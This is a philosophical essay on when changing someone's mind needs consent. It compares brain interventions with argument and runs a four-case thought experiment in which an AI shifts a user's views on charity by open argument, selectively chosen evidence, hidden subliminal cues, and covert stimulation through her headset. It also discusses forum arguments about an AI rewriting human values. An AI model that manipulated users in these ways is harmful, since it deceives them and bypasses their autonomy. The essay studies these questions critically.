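# Persuasion, brain intervention and consent: when an AI that changes minds would need permission

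## What would a consent rule for changing minds cover?

Consent is an agreement by which a person makes it permissible for someone else to do what would otherwise wrong them. Doctors need it before they operate, give a drug that acts on the brain or implant a device that does. People who argue, teach, preach or advertise usually do not need it, although they also try to change what someone believes or wants. This difference has been fairly easy to accept because one conversation rarely changes a person as much as a brain operation can. It would be harder to accept if an artificial intelligence (AI) could change beliefs and values by talking as thoroughly as a drug or an implant could.

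A *consent rule* forbids a given kind of change to a person's mind unless that person has validly agreed to it. Anyone writing such a rule must decide what makes an agreement valid and which kinds of change the rule should cover.

### Valid consent

Medical ethics has the most developed account of valid consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person consents to someone else doing something to them "under a certain description". A man who lets a doctor touch him as part of a cancer examination has agreed only to the touching that is part of that examination. His agreement is valid if he is competent, adequately informed and acting voluntarily.

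Competence is the ability to make the particular decision at hand, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, so it can vary from one decision to the next. Someone with early dementia may be able to choose between two care homes but not to weigh the risks and benefits of heart surgery.

The information condition rules out lies about anything that matters to the decision. It also rules out creating false impressions without lying, as when a doctor states a grim prognosis in Latin so that the patient keeps hoping. Some writers think a doctor need only explain the facts clearly, while others think the patient must also understand them. The second standard is demanding, since many people who join drug trials don't realize that they may get a placebo. Writers also disagree about how much consent is spoiled by mild manipulation, such as putting the hopeful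 news at both the beginning and the end of a prognosis.

Consent is not voluntary when it is coerced. Most philosophers define coercion, roughly, as threatening to make a person seriously worse off than she is or should be unless she agrees. Some bioethicists think that offers so alluring that they cloud judgement also undermine voluntariness. Medical ethicists also widely believe that manipulation makes consent invalid, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reports, but they agree much less about which influences are manipulative.

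Doctors do not have to go through the full consent procedure with every patient. A patient can consent to a blood sample by seeing the needle and holding out an arm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the need for robust consent grows with the risk and impact of the intervention, with how controversial the values at stake are, and with how conflicted and unsupervised the practitioner is. Public health campaigns mostly proceed without robust consent. Most people accept health advertisements. They also accept nudges, which are changes in how options are presented that predictably alter choices without removing any option or changing incentives much. But people sometimes object to influence that consists only of words. Many would accept a ban on smoking in bars that raises the stigma of smoking, partly to push smokers to quit, but most would condemn a doctor who mocked a patient's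 smell for the same purpose.

### Ways of changing a mind

A *neurointervention* is a physical or chemical action on the brain that aims to change mental states. Drugs, magnetic stimulation through the skull and implanted electrodes all count. Much of the ethical debate about them concerns people convicted of crimes. In *Neurointerventions*, Vallentyne asks whether the state may impose them as an alternative to prison, for instance by giving a sex offender drugs that lower his testosterone. The definition he quotes covers interventions that "exert a physical, chemical or biological effect on the brain" so as to make offending less likely. Taken literally, it would also cover a helpful talk with a probation officer, because talking physically affects the brain too.

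Philosophers who write about the subject distinguish two ways of changing a mind. A *direct* intervention acts on the brain physically or chemically. An *indirect* one works through things the person perceives and processes psychologically, such as speech, pictures or the layout of a shop.

Indirect influence includes rational persuasion and manipulation. *Rational persuasion* offers reasons and evidence for the person to assess. *Manipulation* is influence that is neither force nor honest reason-giving. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation, Irving wants Tonya to change her plans. After failing to persuade her with reasons, he might make her feel guilty about her preference, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. Accounts differ on whether such tactics are united by being hidden, by producing faulty beliefs and emotions,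 or by exploiting weaknesses. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, asks why manipulation seems morally problematic in ways that rational persuasion does not.

### The narrow and the broad reading

The simplest consent rule, "do not alter anyone's brain without their consent", would be impossible to follow because everyday interactions change people's brains. If you tell a stranger that the next bus leaves at ten past eight and she still remembers five minutes later, her brain has changed to store that memory. Hearing a joke that makes her laugh or seeing a face she will later recognise also changes her brain.

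Limiting the rule to intended changes would still leave it too broad. It might exempt the joke, but it would cover the teacher, the campaigner and the friend who says "don't marry him", who all intend to change a mind. It would also cover anyone who asks for consent, because valid consent requires informing people, and informing them changes what they believe. If every intended change of belief needed prior consent, nobody could ever obtain the first consent. The *broad reading* of the rule, on which it covers any change of mind, therefore forbids ordinary conversation and makes its own consent procedure impossible.

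The *narrow reading* covers only direct intervention in the brain. It is easy to apply and close to current practice, since the surgeon needs consent and the campaigner does not. But it places no limit on what anyone may do by talking. That is tolerable as long as talking has little power to change minds, but the rule would also allow an AI that could replace someone's values over a week of conversation to do so without their consent.

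Some deliberate changes to a brain may still need permission, even though the literal rule fails and people constantly alter each other's brains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a parallel example in reply to people who defend nudges on the ground that some influence is unavoidable. Jones is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He uses this to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse this bump. Some philosophers defend a right to mental integrity, which is a right against certain significant interferences with one's mind without consent, and they too must say which interferences those are.

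### How the question arose for AI

Almost the same dilemma appears in *Is friendly AI trivial if the AI cannot rewire human values*, a discussion on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI. An academic AI researcher writing as Alerus opened it with a thought experiment about an AI that aims to maximise human well-being, where well-being means more than pleasant sensations and depends on what each person is like. The AI can judge a person's well-being at least as well as the most perceptive human could. It cannot "manually rewire the human brain", and it can influence people's values only as much as humans can today. Alerus asked whether such an AI would be friendly, meaning safe and good for people.

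The restriction was there because of a familiar worry that an AI told to satisfy people might do so more easily by changing what they want than by providing it. Alerus wanted to know whether such an AI would misbehave at once in today's society or would first have to invent new brain technology.

Most respondents thought the restriction excluded very little. One pointed out that humans have already shaped other humans into Nazis and into Jains just by controlling their surroundings, and that an entity which understood the brain and controlled a person's environment from birth could probably produce any recognisably human mind. Others cited the founders of religions and De Beers, which persuaded people to want diamonds. Another asked whose powers should set the limit. An AI that could manipulate people no more than the man across the street might be safe, but one limited to the powers of the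 most manipulative person alive would not be very reassuring. One reply was that defining "rewiring a human brain" too generally would stop the AI from doing anything, because whatever it does affects brains, while defining it too specifically would only slightly limit how it may interfere with people's minds.

Alerus doubted that an AI could persuade anyone of anything, arguing that intelligence does not let you do whatever you like and that nobody in the discussion had given a good reason to think it could. Alerus added that an attempt to turn humanity's values into something repugnant would provoke outrage, which an AI that cared about well-being would want to avoid.

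On the evidence offered, Alerus had a point. Religions and political movements work on millions of people over decades, partly through their children and often with force. De Beers created a taste for a product, which is much less than a new set of values. These examples don't show that an AI could radically change an unwilling adult's values by talking to her, though experimenters have since begun to measure how persuasive AI systems are. The examples do show that people can acquire radically different values without anyone touching their brains, so a consent rule that covered only physical rewiring would miss all such cases.

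One participant suggested replacing the ban with something closer to a consent rule, under which the AI could rewire people only in ways they would approve of before being rewired. The same participant recognized that people would not fully understand what they were approving, so their approval would not meet the requirement in medical ethics that consent be informed. The proposed remedy was to ask what people would want if they were smarter and more like the people they wish they were. This replaces actual consent with hypothetical consent, which someone, presumably the AI, would have to work out.

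A separate forum exchange about a work of fiction went further into what might distinguish talking from rewiring. In the story, an AI called CelestAI may tell the employees of a certain company only things she believes to be true. One reader argued that this hardly restrained her, because she changed people's preferences through what she left out, how she framed the rest and what circumstances she put them in. Another replied that she was changing people's plans by giving them selected information, which is different from surgery on their values. This second reader would let someone try to talk him into murder using facts he did not know, conflicts among his own preferences, or moral arguments new to him. He would not let them hum a tune designed to overwrite his aversion to murder through some glitch in his brain. He thought the person who emerged from the argument would still be an acceptable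 version of himself, while the tune would cause a break between the old person and the new one.

The tune is an awkward case for the narrow reading. It enters through the ear, so it is an indirect intervention, yet the reader who objected to it grouped it with surgery. He distinguished appeals to his own thinking from exploits that bypass it, and granted that the distinction was moral rather than natural. His opponent compared persuasion to a word ladder, the puzzle in which you turn COLD into WARM by changing one letter at a time (CORD, CARD, WARD). The opponent argued that nobody's preferences are fully consistent, that every inconsistency gives a persuader something to work with, and that a capable enough AI could lead a person anywhere through steps that each look reasonable. If the destination is the same, the opponent asked, why should the route matter? That question doesn't depend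 on the claim about what a capable AI could do, which the opponent only asserted.

In *New circumstances, new values?* (2017), Stuart Armstrong asks what happens when a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone you disagree with is also brainwashing. Nearly everybody sees nothing wrong with such a conversation, and it is acceptable under the law and most political ideals since the Enlightenment. Most people object to brainwashing people into obedient followers who will betray all their earlier ideals. No human can currently overwhelm most others in ten minutes of talk, but an AI might. Armstrong remarks that people have fallen in love in less time, and that nobody knows how hard it is, in any absolute sense, to overwhelm someone that quickly.

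Armstrong warns that evidence of what people find acceptable could therefore mislead us. Whether we asked people or watched what they chose, we would conclude that the conversation is fine. But people have only ever approved of conversations that had the usual mild effects, and it is hard to know how much their approval depended on those effects being mild. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly separates ordinary manipulation, such as guilt trips and nagging, from the "global" manipulation in debates about free will, where someone reprograms most of a person's mind by brain engineering or brainwashing. Armstrong's AI would use an everyday method, conversation, to produce the global kind of change.

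### Four test cases

To find out how much the means matter, we have to keep the result the same and vary only how it comes about. Take Joan, a dental technician who earns £40,000 a year and gives a few coins to charity when a collector asks her. She talks to an AI system most evenings. A month later she is convinced that she ought to give a tenth of her income to a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. She wants to do it, and she sets up a monthly payment of £333. There are four versions of what happened during that month.

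1. *Open argument.* The AI tells Joan that it hopes to convince her. It sets out the case for giving and the best objections to it, and it answers her questions truthfully. She thinks it over and comes to agree.
2. *Selected evidence.* Joan again thinks it over, and everything the AI tells her is true. But it has picked out the studies in which the nets saved the most lives and kept quiet about the weaker results, because it predicts that this will win her over.
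3. *Hidden cue.* The AI gives no argument. While it helps her with recipes and her tax return, it works a pattern into its words and pictures which she does not notice, and which leaves her with the conviction.
4. *Brain stimulation.* Joan wears a magnetic headset for her migraines, and the AI controls it. One evening it adds a series of pulses that produce the conviction directly. She notices nothing.

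Joan has not agreed beforehand to have her mind changed about charity in any of the four versions. She consented to the headset only as a treatment for migraine. The effects in the last two versions are stipulated. No existing stimulator can instil a belief about bed nets, and the power of subliminal messages is almost certainly wildly exaggerated, according to an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The second version is ordinary, though according to the same entry, choosing which accurate information to present may already be manipulative.

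In all four versions, Joan's conviction is equally strong, lasts as long, costs her the same amount of money and leaves her equally content. Her understanding of why she gives is harder to equalise. After the open argument, she can trace her view back to considerations she examined. After the stimulation, she may give the same reasons if a friend asks, but those reasons did not change her mind. Anyone who counts this understanding as part of the result will say that the four results differ.

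Each step from one version to the next changes mainly one thing. In the second version, the AI stops being candid. In the third, it stops giving Joan reasons, and in the fourth, it bypasses her senses. The narrow reading of the consent rule forbids only the stimulation, while the broad reading forbids all four versions, including the open argument. Most people would probably object to the hidden cue about as much as to the stimulation and be unsure about the selected evidence, and neither reading matches those reactions.

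All four versions leave open how easily Joan could have resisted. In the first, the AI might be about as convincing as a well-read friend. It might also be so good at finding the argument that works on a particular listener that anyone in her place would have agreed. In that case, it is having the conversation Armstrong describes, even though everything it says is honest.

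## Why does altering a brain need consent when arguing usually does not?

Lawyers and medical ethicists usually explain the need for consent by pointing to the patient's body. Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, imagine an intruder who enters your bedroom while you sleep and injects you with a tiny amount of sterile saline. The injection has no effect that you could notice, but he has still wronged you, and more seriously than if he had only entered the room. They explain this by a right to bodily integrity, a right against significant interference with your body without your consent. English textbooks on medical law treat consent the same way. A doctor who touches a patient without consent commits a battery, however kind his motive, unless he has a legal defence.

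Although this also seems to explain why arguing needs no consent, since someone who argues with you doesn't touch you, it doesn't fit the case of Joan's headset well. She agreed to wear the headset, and it touches her no more than usual on the evening when it adds the extra pulses. She would object to what the pulses did to her mind.

### Wrongs to the mind

Douglas and Forsberg compare two cases to separate interference with the mind from interference with the body. In one, a barista thinks a regular customer looks a little down and secretly slips a mild antidepressant into his coffee, which lifts his mood for a few hours. In the other, she thinks he looks wheezy and slips him a mild asthma drug, which helps him breathe for a few hours. She means well both times, and the two drugs interfere with his body to about the same degree. They find giving the antidepressant more seriously wrong,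 or at least wrong in a different way. They suggest that it also breaches a duty not to interfere with other people's minds.

The comparison is imperfect, since a man who breathes more easily will probably feel better too. Douglas (2024) gives a more closely controlled one in *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference*. You secretly put electrodes on the head of your sleeping housemate, Lucien, and run a small current through his brain. In one version, the current makes his dreams a little less gloomy. In the other, it changes his brain to the same extent but, by stipulation, changes nothing in his mental life. Douglas judges that lightening the dreams is the more serious wrong, or at least a different one, and only the effect on Lucien's mind could explain this.

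Douglas chose dreams to rule out other explanations. Some scholars define mental integrity as a kind of control. Lavazza, quoted in *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*, calls it "the individual's mastery of his mental states". But the gloom in Lucien's dreams comes from a drug that someone else put in his drink, so he had no control over it to lose. He never remembers the dreams, and they don't affect how he thinks or chooses when awake, so you haven't disturbed his reasoning either. If you have still wronged him by altering his mind, he must have a right against interference with his mind as such. The intuition that altering his mind wrongs him is rather faint, though. Someone who thinks the only wrong here is sneaking electrodes onto a sleeper's head doesn't need the further right to explain it.

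In another of Douglas and Forsberg's cases, you have had a sore leg since running a half-marathon. Your housemate, a budding neuroscientist, sneaks into your room and holds magnets just above your scalp, over the parts of the brain responsible for the sensation of pain. For the next few days your leg hurts less, although the underlying problem remains. Douglas and Forsberg think that she acts wrongly, but they doubt that the law of bodily integrity could deal with her, since she never touches you. Her magnets do change your brain, which is part of your body, but so does speech. If every such change counted as bodily interference, we would be back with the broad reading of the consent rule, which forbids ordinary conversation.

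### The case for a right to mental integrity

Douglas and Forsberg offer three rationales for a legal right to mental integrity. One of them, the appeal to intuition, draws on cases like these and on what people think about brainwashing. Most people would object if someone hypnotised them against their will or altered their desires with subliminal images, and the bodily effects can't explain why. But Douglas and Forsberg caution that states should perhaps keep out of people's minds simply because they would do more harm than good, in which case the ban would not depend on anyone's rights.

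According to the appeal to justificatory consistency, the reasons for protecting the body are also reasons for protecting the mind. Some philosophers think people have a right to bodily integrity because they own themselves, or because they are sovereign over themselves as a state is over its territory. If so, people have rights over their minds too, since most current accounts of the self give the mind a larger part in it than the body. Other philosophers think the right exists to protect people's interest in running their own lives, which involuntary hypnosis threatens as much as an assault does. The argument leaves open what would count as violating a person's right over their mind.

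The appeal to technological development is a response to people who think the right is unnecessary. Some hold that nobody can really invade a mind. Others hold that existing law already covers the means, because drugs and implants interfere with the body. The example of the housemate's magnets counters both views. Sceptics also say that courts could not detect changes in mental states, and Douglas and Forsberg answer that brain imaging may make this easier. They also consider influences that don't act on the brain directly. A broad version of the right might cover cafeteria nudges, random rewards in computer games and bottomless newsfeeds, none of which the law of bodily integrity could regulate. The reasoning could extend to conversation. If lawmakers left the mind unprotected because nobody could overpower it, that reason would no longer hold once an AI could do so by talking.

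Douglas and Forsberg say they are "not at all convinced" that these rationales justify a right to mental integrity. They also expect the right to have limits like those of bodily integrity. Waving your hand near someone's arm and making the hairs quiver doesn't infringe his bodily integrity, because the effect is too small. Telling him a disgusting story that makes him retch doesn't infringe it either, although spiking his drink to make him retch would. By analogy, they doubt that a persuasive argument infringes anyone's mental integrity, even if it causes significant mental changes without consent. They leave open which means would infringe the right and how large the effect would have to be.

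The story and the spiked drink, like Joan's four versions, produce the same result by different means. The comparison makes it plausible that the means matter, but it doesn't explain why. Douglas's *Protecting Minds* (2026) has since proposed that the right covers some influences, including subliminal images and neurointerventions, that work through processes that don't respond to reasons for or against the change. Similarly, Ratoff's *The Right to Mental Autonomy* (2024) argues that people have a right to form their attitudes in light of reasons.

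Douglas (2026), in *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"*, a short piece about the book, suggests that the wrong may be greater when the mental state affected is more important. A state can be important because many others depend on it or because the person identifies with it, so Joan's new conviction about charity probably matters more than a customer's mood over one morning. Douglas is unsure whether to count knock-on effects, such as a passion for model trains that a man develops after you secretly lift his gloom.

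### Mendlow's narrower right

In *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?* (2018), the legal philosopher Gabriel Mendlow defends a narrower right against "direct and forcible manipulation" of the mind, and uses it to explain why the state may not punish people for thoughts alone. He holds that the state may punish only what it may in principle stop by force. Since it may not force a thought out of someone's head merely because the thought is wicked, it may not punish the thought either.

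If you intend to commit a crime, the government may question you, follow you and try to talk you out of it. It may not make you drop the plan by drugging you, gassing you, or using light and sound to hypnotise you against your will. Hypnosis works through the eyes and ears, so Mendlow's use of "direct" includes some influences that count as indirect in debates about neurointerventions. The right he describes would therefore cover Joan's hidden cue as well as the brain stimulation, if an influence she never notices can count as forcible.

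The right is not absolute. In *Washington v. Harper* (1990), the US Supreme Court let the state force antipsychotic drugs on a prisoner who has a serious mental illness and is dangerous to himself or others, if the treatment is in his medical interest. Mendlow thinks the prisoner keeps his right even when public necessity overrides it. That view would explain why the treatment must end as soon as possible and be no more intrusive than necessary. It also means that whoever intrudes must justify doing so.

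Mendlow suspects that the right comes from what it is to be a person. The contents of your mind make you the individual you are, far more than your actions do, so you have an interest in controlling them. But an argument can change those contents too, which makes it harder to see why talk should be exempt. When a police officer starts talking to you, he makes you see and hear things and believe that you do. Mendlow tentatively suggests that the right may not cover perceptions and beliefs of that sort. This doesn't explain Joan's case, because her values are much closer to the centre of who she is. Compulsory schooling instils beliefs and dispositions of the kind that the right protects, but Mendlow suggests that it may be acceptable because a liberal education engages a child's rational faculties, whereas brainwashing bypasses them.

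### Why talking might be exempt

It may be better to begin with the rights that make consent necessary. Douglas observes that if you compliment a stranger on his outfit or tell him off for dropping litter, you change his mental states without giving him a chance to refuse, and you don't wrong him. In his view, a person has a right to refuse something only if a deeper right already forbids others to do it to her. Anyone who wants to exempt argument from the need for consent must therefore show that arguing doesn't infringe the deeper right, or that something outweighs the infringement.

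The speaker's interest in speech could at most outweigh the listener's claim to be asked first. People need to tell others what they think, partly to find out what is wrong with it, and having to ask first would stifle much conversation. But surgeons have a strong interest in practising their profession, and nobody thinks this lets them operate without consent. Speech may be different because a speaker can express her thought fully and still leave the listener to decide what to make of it.

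It is doubtful that an AI has any interest of this kind, though the company that runs it does, and so do people who use it to express their views. But if the AI picks each sentence because its model of Joan predicts that the sentence will persuade her, and it would have told someone else the opposite, the company is not telling Joan what it thinks. It has an interest in changing her mind, as the barista had in changing her customer's mood, and that interest carries much less weight.

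Listeners have an interest in hearing reasons. According to Stevens and Casey, in *Asking before Arguing?*, most people who study argument think that arguing with someone respects her autonomy, because it lets her judge the reasons for herself. She also needs information from others to correct her mistakes and find ways of getting what she wants. But an interest in receiving something doesn't remove the need for consent, as with the wheezy customer's interest in breathing. People also sometimes have good reasons not to listen. In Stevens and Casey's example, someone refuses to hear evidence that her partner is unfaithful because her country's oppressive laws make it impossible to leave.

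Reasons do have one advantage over the asthma drug, since the listener can examine and reject them. An AI with a detailed model of Joan could help her do this. If it knows what she has misunderstood about malaria, it can explain the point better than a leaflet could. But it could also use that knowledge to find the true statements she is least likely to question. Her interest in hearing reasons therefore supports open argument, but gives little support to evidence the AI selected for its effect on her.

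Tacit agreement is a third possible explanation. Mendlow wonders whether people implicitly consent to being spoken to just by going about with open eyes and ears. Stevens and Casey similarly suggest that speakers can usually assume a listener would, if asked, agree to hear a mundane argument, such as that she should wear a coat because it is raining. People make much the same assumption when they hug someone they love. Stevens and Casey accept that relying on such assumptions is controversial.

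Even real agreement to a conversation may cover less than the speaker supposes. A discussion of whether criminal sentences are just can lead, by logical steps, to whether God's foreknowledge is coherent, and someone who agreed to discuss the first topic may not have agreed to discuss the second. Joan's evening conversations with her AI could drift in the same way from her tax return to her duty to give. Even if she expects to hear arguments, her expectations come from talking to people, who may know her less well and argue less skilfully than this AI. Armstrong's warning about people's approval of conversation also applies to their tacit agreement, which may not extend to a speaker with far more power over them than any they have met.

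A listener can at least end the conversation, whereas a patient under anaesthetic cannot get off the operating table. Stevens and Casey's account of belief makes this contrast less sharp. They point out that you can run away from a surgeon if nobody is restraining you, but you can't make yourself believe by sheer will that you need the operation. Beliefs form in response to the reasons you perceive, and you control them only indirectly, by choosing what to read, whom to listen to and what to avoid. By the time you have understood an argument, it may already have affected your beliefs, and the speaker can often time it so that you are engaged before you know what is happening.

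Freedom to leave therefore protects only people who realise in time that they might want to. The barista's customer was free to leave his coffee, but he didn't know that something had been added to it. An AI that knows Joan well could pick moments when she is receptive and avoid remarks that would put her off, so that she never thinks of leaving. In the open argument, the AI restores some of that protection by telling her its aim at the start.

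### Perhaps argument is not exempt

The difficulties with these explanations suggest a rival view, that arguing also needs justification but is easy to justify. On this view, an argument interferes with a mind much as a drug does, but usually with so little risk and so much benefit that nobody has to ask first. Stevens and Casey, who come closest to this view, understand autonomy as steering your life by your own assessment of your reasons. Because beliefs depend on one another, one new belief can lead to many others, and the speaker can't be certain how far the change will spread. Every argument therefore carries some risk of disrupting a person's efforts to steer her own beliefs.

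Stories, opinions and displays of emotion carry the same risk, and so does asking permission to argue. A rule requiring consent for any risk at all would therefore fail as the broad reading does. Stevens and Casey conclude that some risk must be acceptable, and they ask whether arguing is riskier than other kinds of talk.

Stevens and Casey find arguing riskier than altering a brain in one respect and safer in another. Someone who argues presents a consideration *as a reason*, which puts pressure on the listener to welcome the change in her mind as well as undergo it, so any infringement is more severe. But presenting something as a reason also alerts her that someone is trying to persuade her and that the reason may be a bad one. She can then examine it or look for replies. They call this alert "due notice" and think it usually makes asking for consent unnecessary.

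The notice doesn't always prompt listeners to think critically. Citing a socially admired expert can make them less critical, even when the citation is legitimate. People are also less critical of arguments for what they already believe. Distress has a similar effect. Over a relaxed dinner, you may be able to weigh a friend's thoughts about where your ageing mother should live, but not when she has just gone into hospital and anxious relatives surround you. In such cases the speaker may have to ask permission first, or take other steps to help the listener think critically.

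Stevens and Casey also think speakers should ask before making what they call momentous arguments, which directly concern a person's identity, view of the world or central projects and could change them profoundly. An argument about God's existence may be mundane for a comfortable agnostic but momentous for a believer struggling with unwanted doubts. If someone says she doesn't want to hear an argument, the speaker should normally respect that, even if there was no need to ask first.

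In the open argument, the version of Joan's story that looked least troubling, the AI tells Joan clearly that it hopes to convince her. But it wants her to give away a tenth of her income every month, and Stevens and Casey don't treat an argument as safely mundane if it would cause a major and sustained change in behaviour. By their standard, the AI should probably ask Joan's permission before it makes its case, rather than only telling her its aim.

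They add that listeners usually know better than speakers which subjects matter deeply to them and whether they are in a fit state to think. An AI with a close model of the listener would narrow that gap. If it raised one of Joan's deepest commitments because it knew what mattered to her, it could not claim ignorance, as a friend who raised the subject by accident could.

Stevens and Casey allow strong moral reasons, including the well-being of other people, to outweigh the duty to ask, and the AI could point to the children whom the bed nets would protect from malaria. But asking takes only one sentence, and it would leave the children worse off only if Joan were likely to refuse. In that case, by not asking, the AI would deprive her of a refusal she would actually have made.

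## Does the physical route into the mind matter morally?

A drug or a brain implant usually carries physical risks that a conversation doesn't, may work without the person noticing, and can have effects that talking rarely has. Anyone who defends the narrow reading of the consent rule, which covers only direct intervention in the brain, has to show that the physical route matters apart from these differences. They would have to show that stimulating Joan's brain is worse than influencing her through her eyes and ears, even when the secrecy, the risk and the resulting conviction are the same.

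Much of the debate goes back to a 2014 article by the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel. They argued that the law protects bodies and brains systematically but minds only in fragments. To fill this gap, they proposed a legal right to mental self-determination, according to Douglas and Forsberg. Bublitz and Merkel also thought that the route by which an influence reaches the mind affects how much control a person has over it, and so how far it threatens that right.

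### Bublitz and Merkel's argument from control

The argument doesn't depend on the idea that drugs change the brain while words change the mind. In a comment printed with Focquaert and Schermer's reply in *Moral Enhancement* (2015), Bublitz grants that talk therapy changes the brain too. Directness also can't mean a short chain of causes. Bublitz compares someone who watches psychedelic patterns on a large screen with someone who takes a drug that makes her see such patterns. Light from the screen triggers brain activity once it hits the retina, whereas the body must digest the drug, metabolise it and carry it across the blood-brain barrier, so the screen is more direct if we count the steps.

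Bublitz and Merkel instead classify influences by whether they come through the senses. On their definition, quoted in *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*, an indirect intervention is a stimulus that a person sees, hears, smells or feels, even if she doesn't consciously notice it, and that her psychological mechanisms then process. A direct intervention reaches the brain by some other route. Physics and chemistry can largely explain the effects of a magnetic pulse, but explaining the effects of an insult requires knowing what it meant to the person who heard it.

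The next step in the argument is that people have the most control over what they consciously perceive. When the AI tells Joan how many children the bed nets protect, she can doubt the figure, ask where it comes from, or decide that it has no bearing on what she owes to strangers. She has less control over a stimulus that she processes without noticing it. She typically has little or no control over a drug or a pulse, because it changes her state of mind without first giving her anything to think about. Bublitz and Merkel don't suppose that anyone has complete control of her mind, since people can't believe, concentrate or remember at will. The argument requires only that people can check some of what reaches them through the senses before they believe it.

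Bublitz and Merkel derive a right to control one's own mental states from the idea that people own themselves. They conclude that others must refrain from severe interference that works by "undermining mental control or exploiting pre-existing mental weaknesses", and they want to make such interference a crime. According to Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, the interferences they have in mind include spiking a drink with a drug that acts on the brain, magnetic stimulation without consent, and subliminal imagery.

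Subliminal images enter through the eyes, so they are indirect by Bublitz and Merkel's own definition. The right and the offence that would protect it therefore don't depend on whether an influence comes through the senses. The offence concerns loss of control, and the route only indicates how much control a person is likely to have.

Bublitz relies more heavily on the physical route in a later chapter, *Why Means Matter*. He proposes that the law prohibit direct interventions in other people's minds without their consent, with few exceptions, and presume that indirect ones are permissible, especially those that count as free speech. He calls this a normative dualism rather than an ontological one, meaning that the law should treat the two kinds of intervention differently even though mind and brain are not separate things. A legislature could agree for a practical reason, because a court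 can more easily establish that someone spiked a drink than that a listener could not control how a message affected them.

The chapter's second reason for the rule is that direct interventions misappropriate the brain's mechanisms. Bublitz makes a related point in his comment on Focquaert and Schermer. He suggests that even when people lack conscious control, the brain as a whole has more control over the stimuli that evolution shaped it to process than over electricity, magnetic fields or chemical changes. He admits that this is an empirical assumption and may have exceptions. An AI of the kind Armstrong describes, which could overwhelm someone in ten minutes of talk, might well be one. Human beings evolved among speakers who were roughly as clever as their listeners and knew them imperfectly. Any defences against speech that humans acquired may not work against a speaker that can predict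 how they will take each sentence.

### Levy's parity principle

The philosopher Neil Levy thinks the route makes no moral difference in itself. In *The presumption against direct manipulation*, a chapter of his book *Neuroethics* (2007), he examines the objections behind what he calls a presumption in favour of traditional means of changing minds. He also notes that many people judge a medical intervention more leniently when it treats a disease than when it improves a normal ability. Intuitions that seem to condemn the route may therefore be responding to the purpose of the brain stimulation. Joan objects to the pulses that make her charitable but not to the ones that treat her migraine, although both reach her brain in the same way.

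Levy's alternative is the *parity principle*, which he states in a strong and a weak version, both quoted here from Heinrichs's *Against Strong Ethical Parity* (2017). According to the strong version, because the mind extends into the world around it, changes to "external props used for thinking" are, other things being equal, "ethically on a par with alterations of the brain". According to the weak version, which does not depend on where the mind is, the two are on a par "to the precise extent to which" the reasons for objecting to changing the brain also apply to changing its surroundings.

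The strong version rests on the extended mind thesis of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. In their example, Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has dementia, writes down what he needs to know in a notebook. He looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what certain neurons do for Inga, so it is part of his mind. Their conditions include that Otto can easily get at the notebook and more or less automatically accepts what it contains.

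If minds extend into notebooks and phones, people intervene in one another's minds all the time, and acting on the brain no longer looks like a special kind of intrusion. Danaher, in *Why Internal Moral Enhancement Might Be Politically Better than External Moral Enhancement*, observes that Levy uses parity both to make people more willing to accept technologies that act on the brain and to make them take interference with a person's surroundings more seriously. Someone who objects to surgically erasing a person's memories should perhaps also object to erasing the records on her phone.

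Critics have focused on the strong version. Heinrichs shows that it doesn't follow from the extended mind thesis alone. It also requires that everything which contributes to the working of a mind has the same moral value, and he doubts this. Destroying Otto's notebook would be a serious wrong, but it seems less serious than destroying the part of his brain that remembers to use it. Covering the paper you are doing a sum on also seems different from using a magnetic pulse to disable the part of your brain that is doing the sum.

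DeMarco and Ford (2014), in *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle*, also reject the strong version, including its reliance on the extended mind. They accept that minds depend on external props, and they substantially revise the weak version on that basis. Danaher collects three differences that critics have noted between brains and props. Otto can replace a lost notebook, but nobody can replace a destroyed hippocampus, which people need to form lasting memories. A memory in the brain affects a person's perceptions, desires and plans, while a notebook entry stays the same until somebody changes it. Altering a memory in the brain can also affect conscious experience much more deeply than altering a notebook entry.

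These differences explain why harming a brain is often worse than damaging a prop. They don't show that the route matters in itself, because each concerns what happens to the person or how easily she can recover. Danaher accepts all three and still endorses weak parity. He can do so because weak parity only requires people to apply the same reasons to brains and to surroundings, and leaves open whether those reasons carry over in a particular case.

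Neither version fits Joan's story exactly, since both compare the brain with the props outside it. In all four versions of her story, the AI changes what she believes and wants rather than an outside prop such as a notebook. The AI system could itself be part of her extended mind if she relied on it as Otto relies on his notebook. Tesink and colleagues argue that if minds extend in this way, the right to mental integrity covers much more than the brain and may protect some devices as parts of the person who uses them. But for the system to be part of her mind, Joan would have to accept what it tells her more or less automatically. In the open argument she questions it, so she is treating it then as a speaker and not as her memory.

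In a talk replying to Bublitz and Merkel, Levy defends a more general claim that bears on Joan. He holds that whether it is morally acceptable to change a mind, one's own or someone else's, depends on how the change affects the person and not on the means used. He argues that indirect interventions, which people process psychologically, can destroy as much control as direct ones and can produce states that reflect the person just as poorly. He also considers some direct interventions morally unproblematic. He thinks the distinction is not even a useful rule of thumb, because indirect interventions threaten people's autonomy far more often and far more deeply, and will for the foreseeable future.

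Counting threats in this way doesn't show how dangerous each intervention is. More people hurt themselves on staircases than on tightropes, because almost everyone uses stairs and hardly anyone walks a tightrope. Similarly, indirect influence could do most of the damage even if each direct intervention were more dangerous. The count is, however, a reason to reject a consent rule that covers only the direct route, since such a rule would miss most of the harm.

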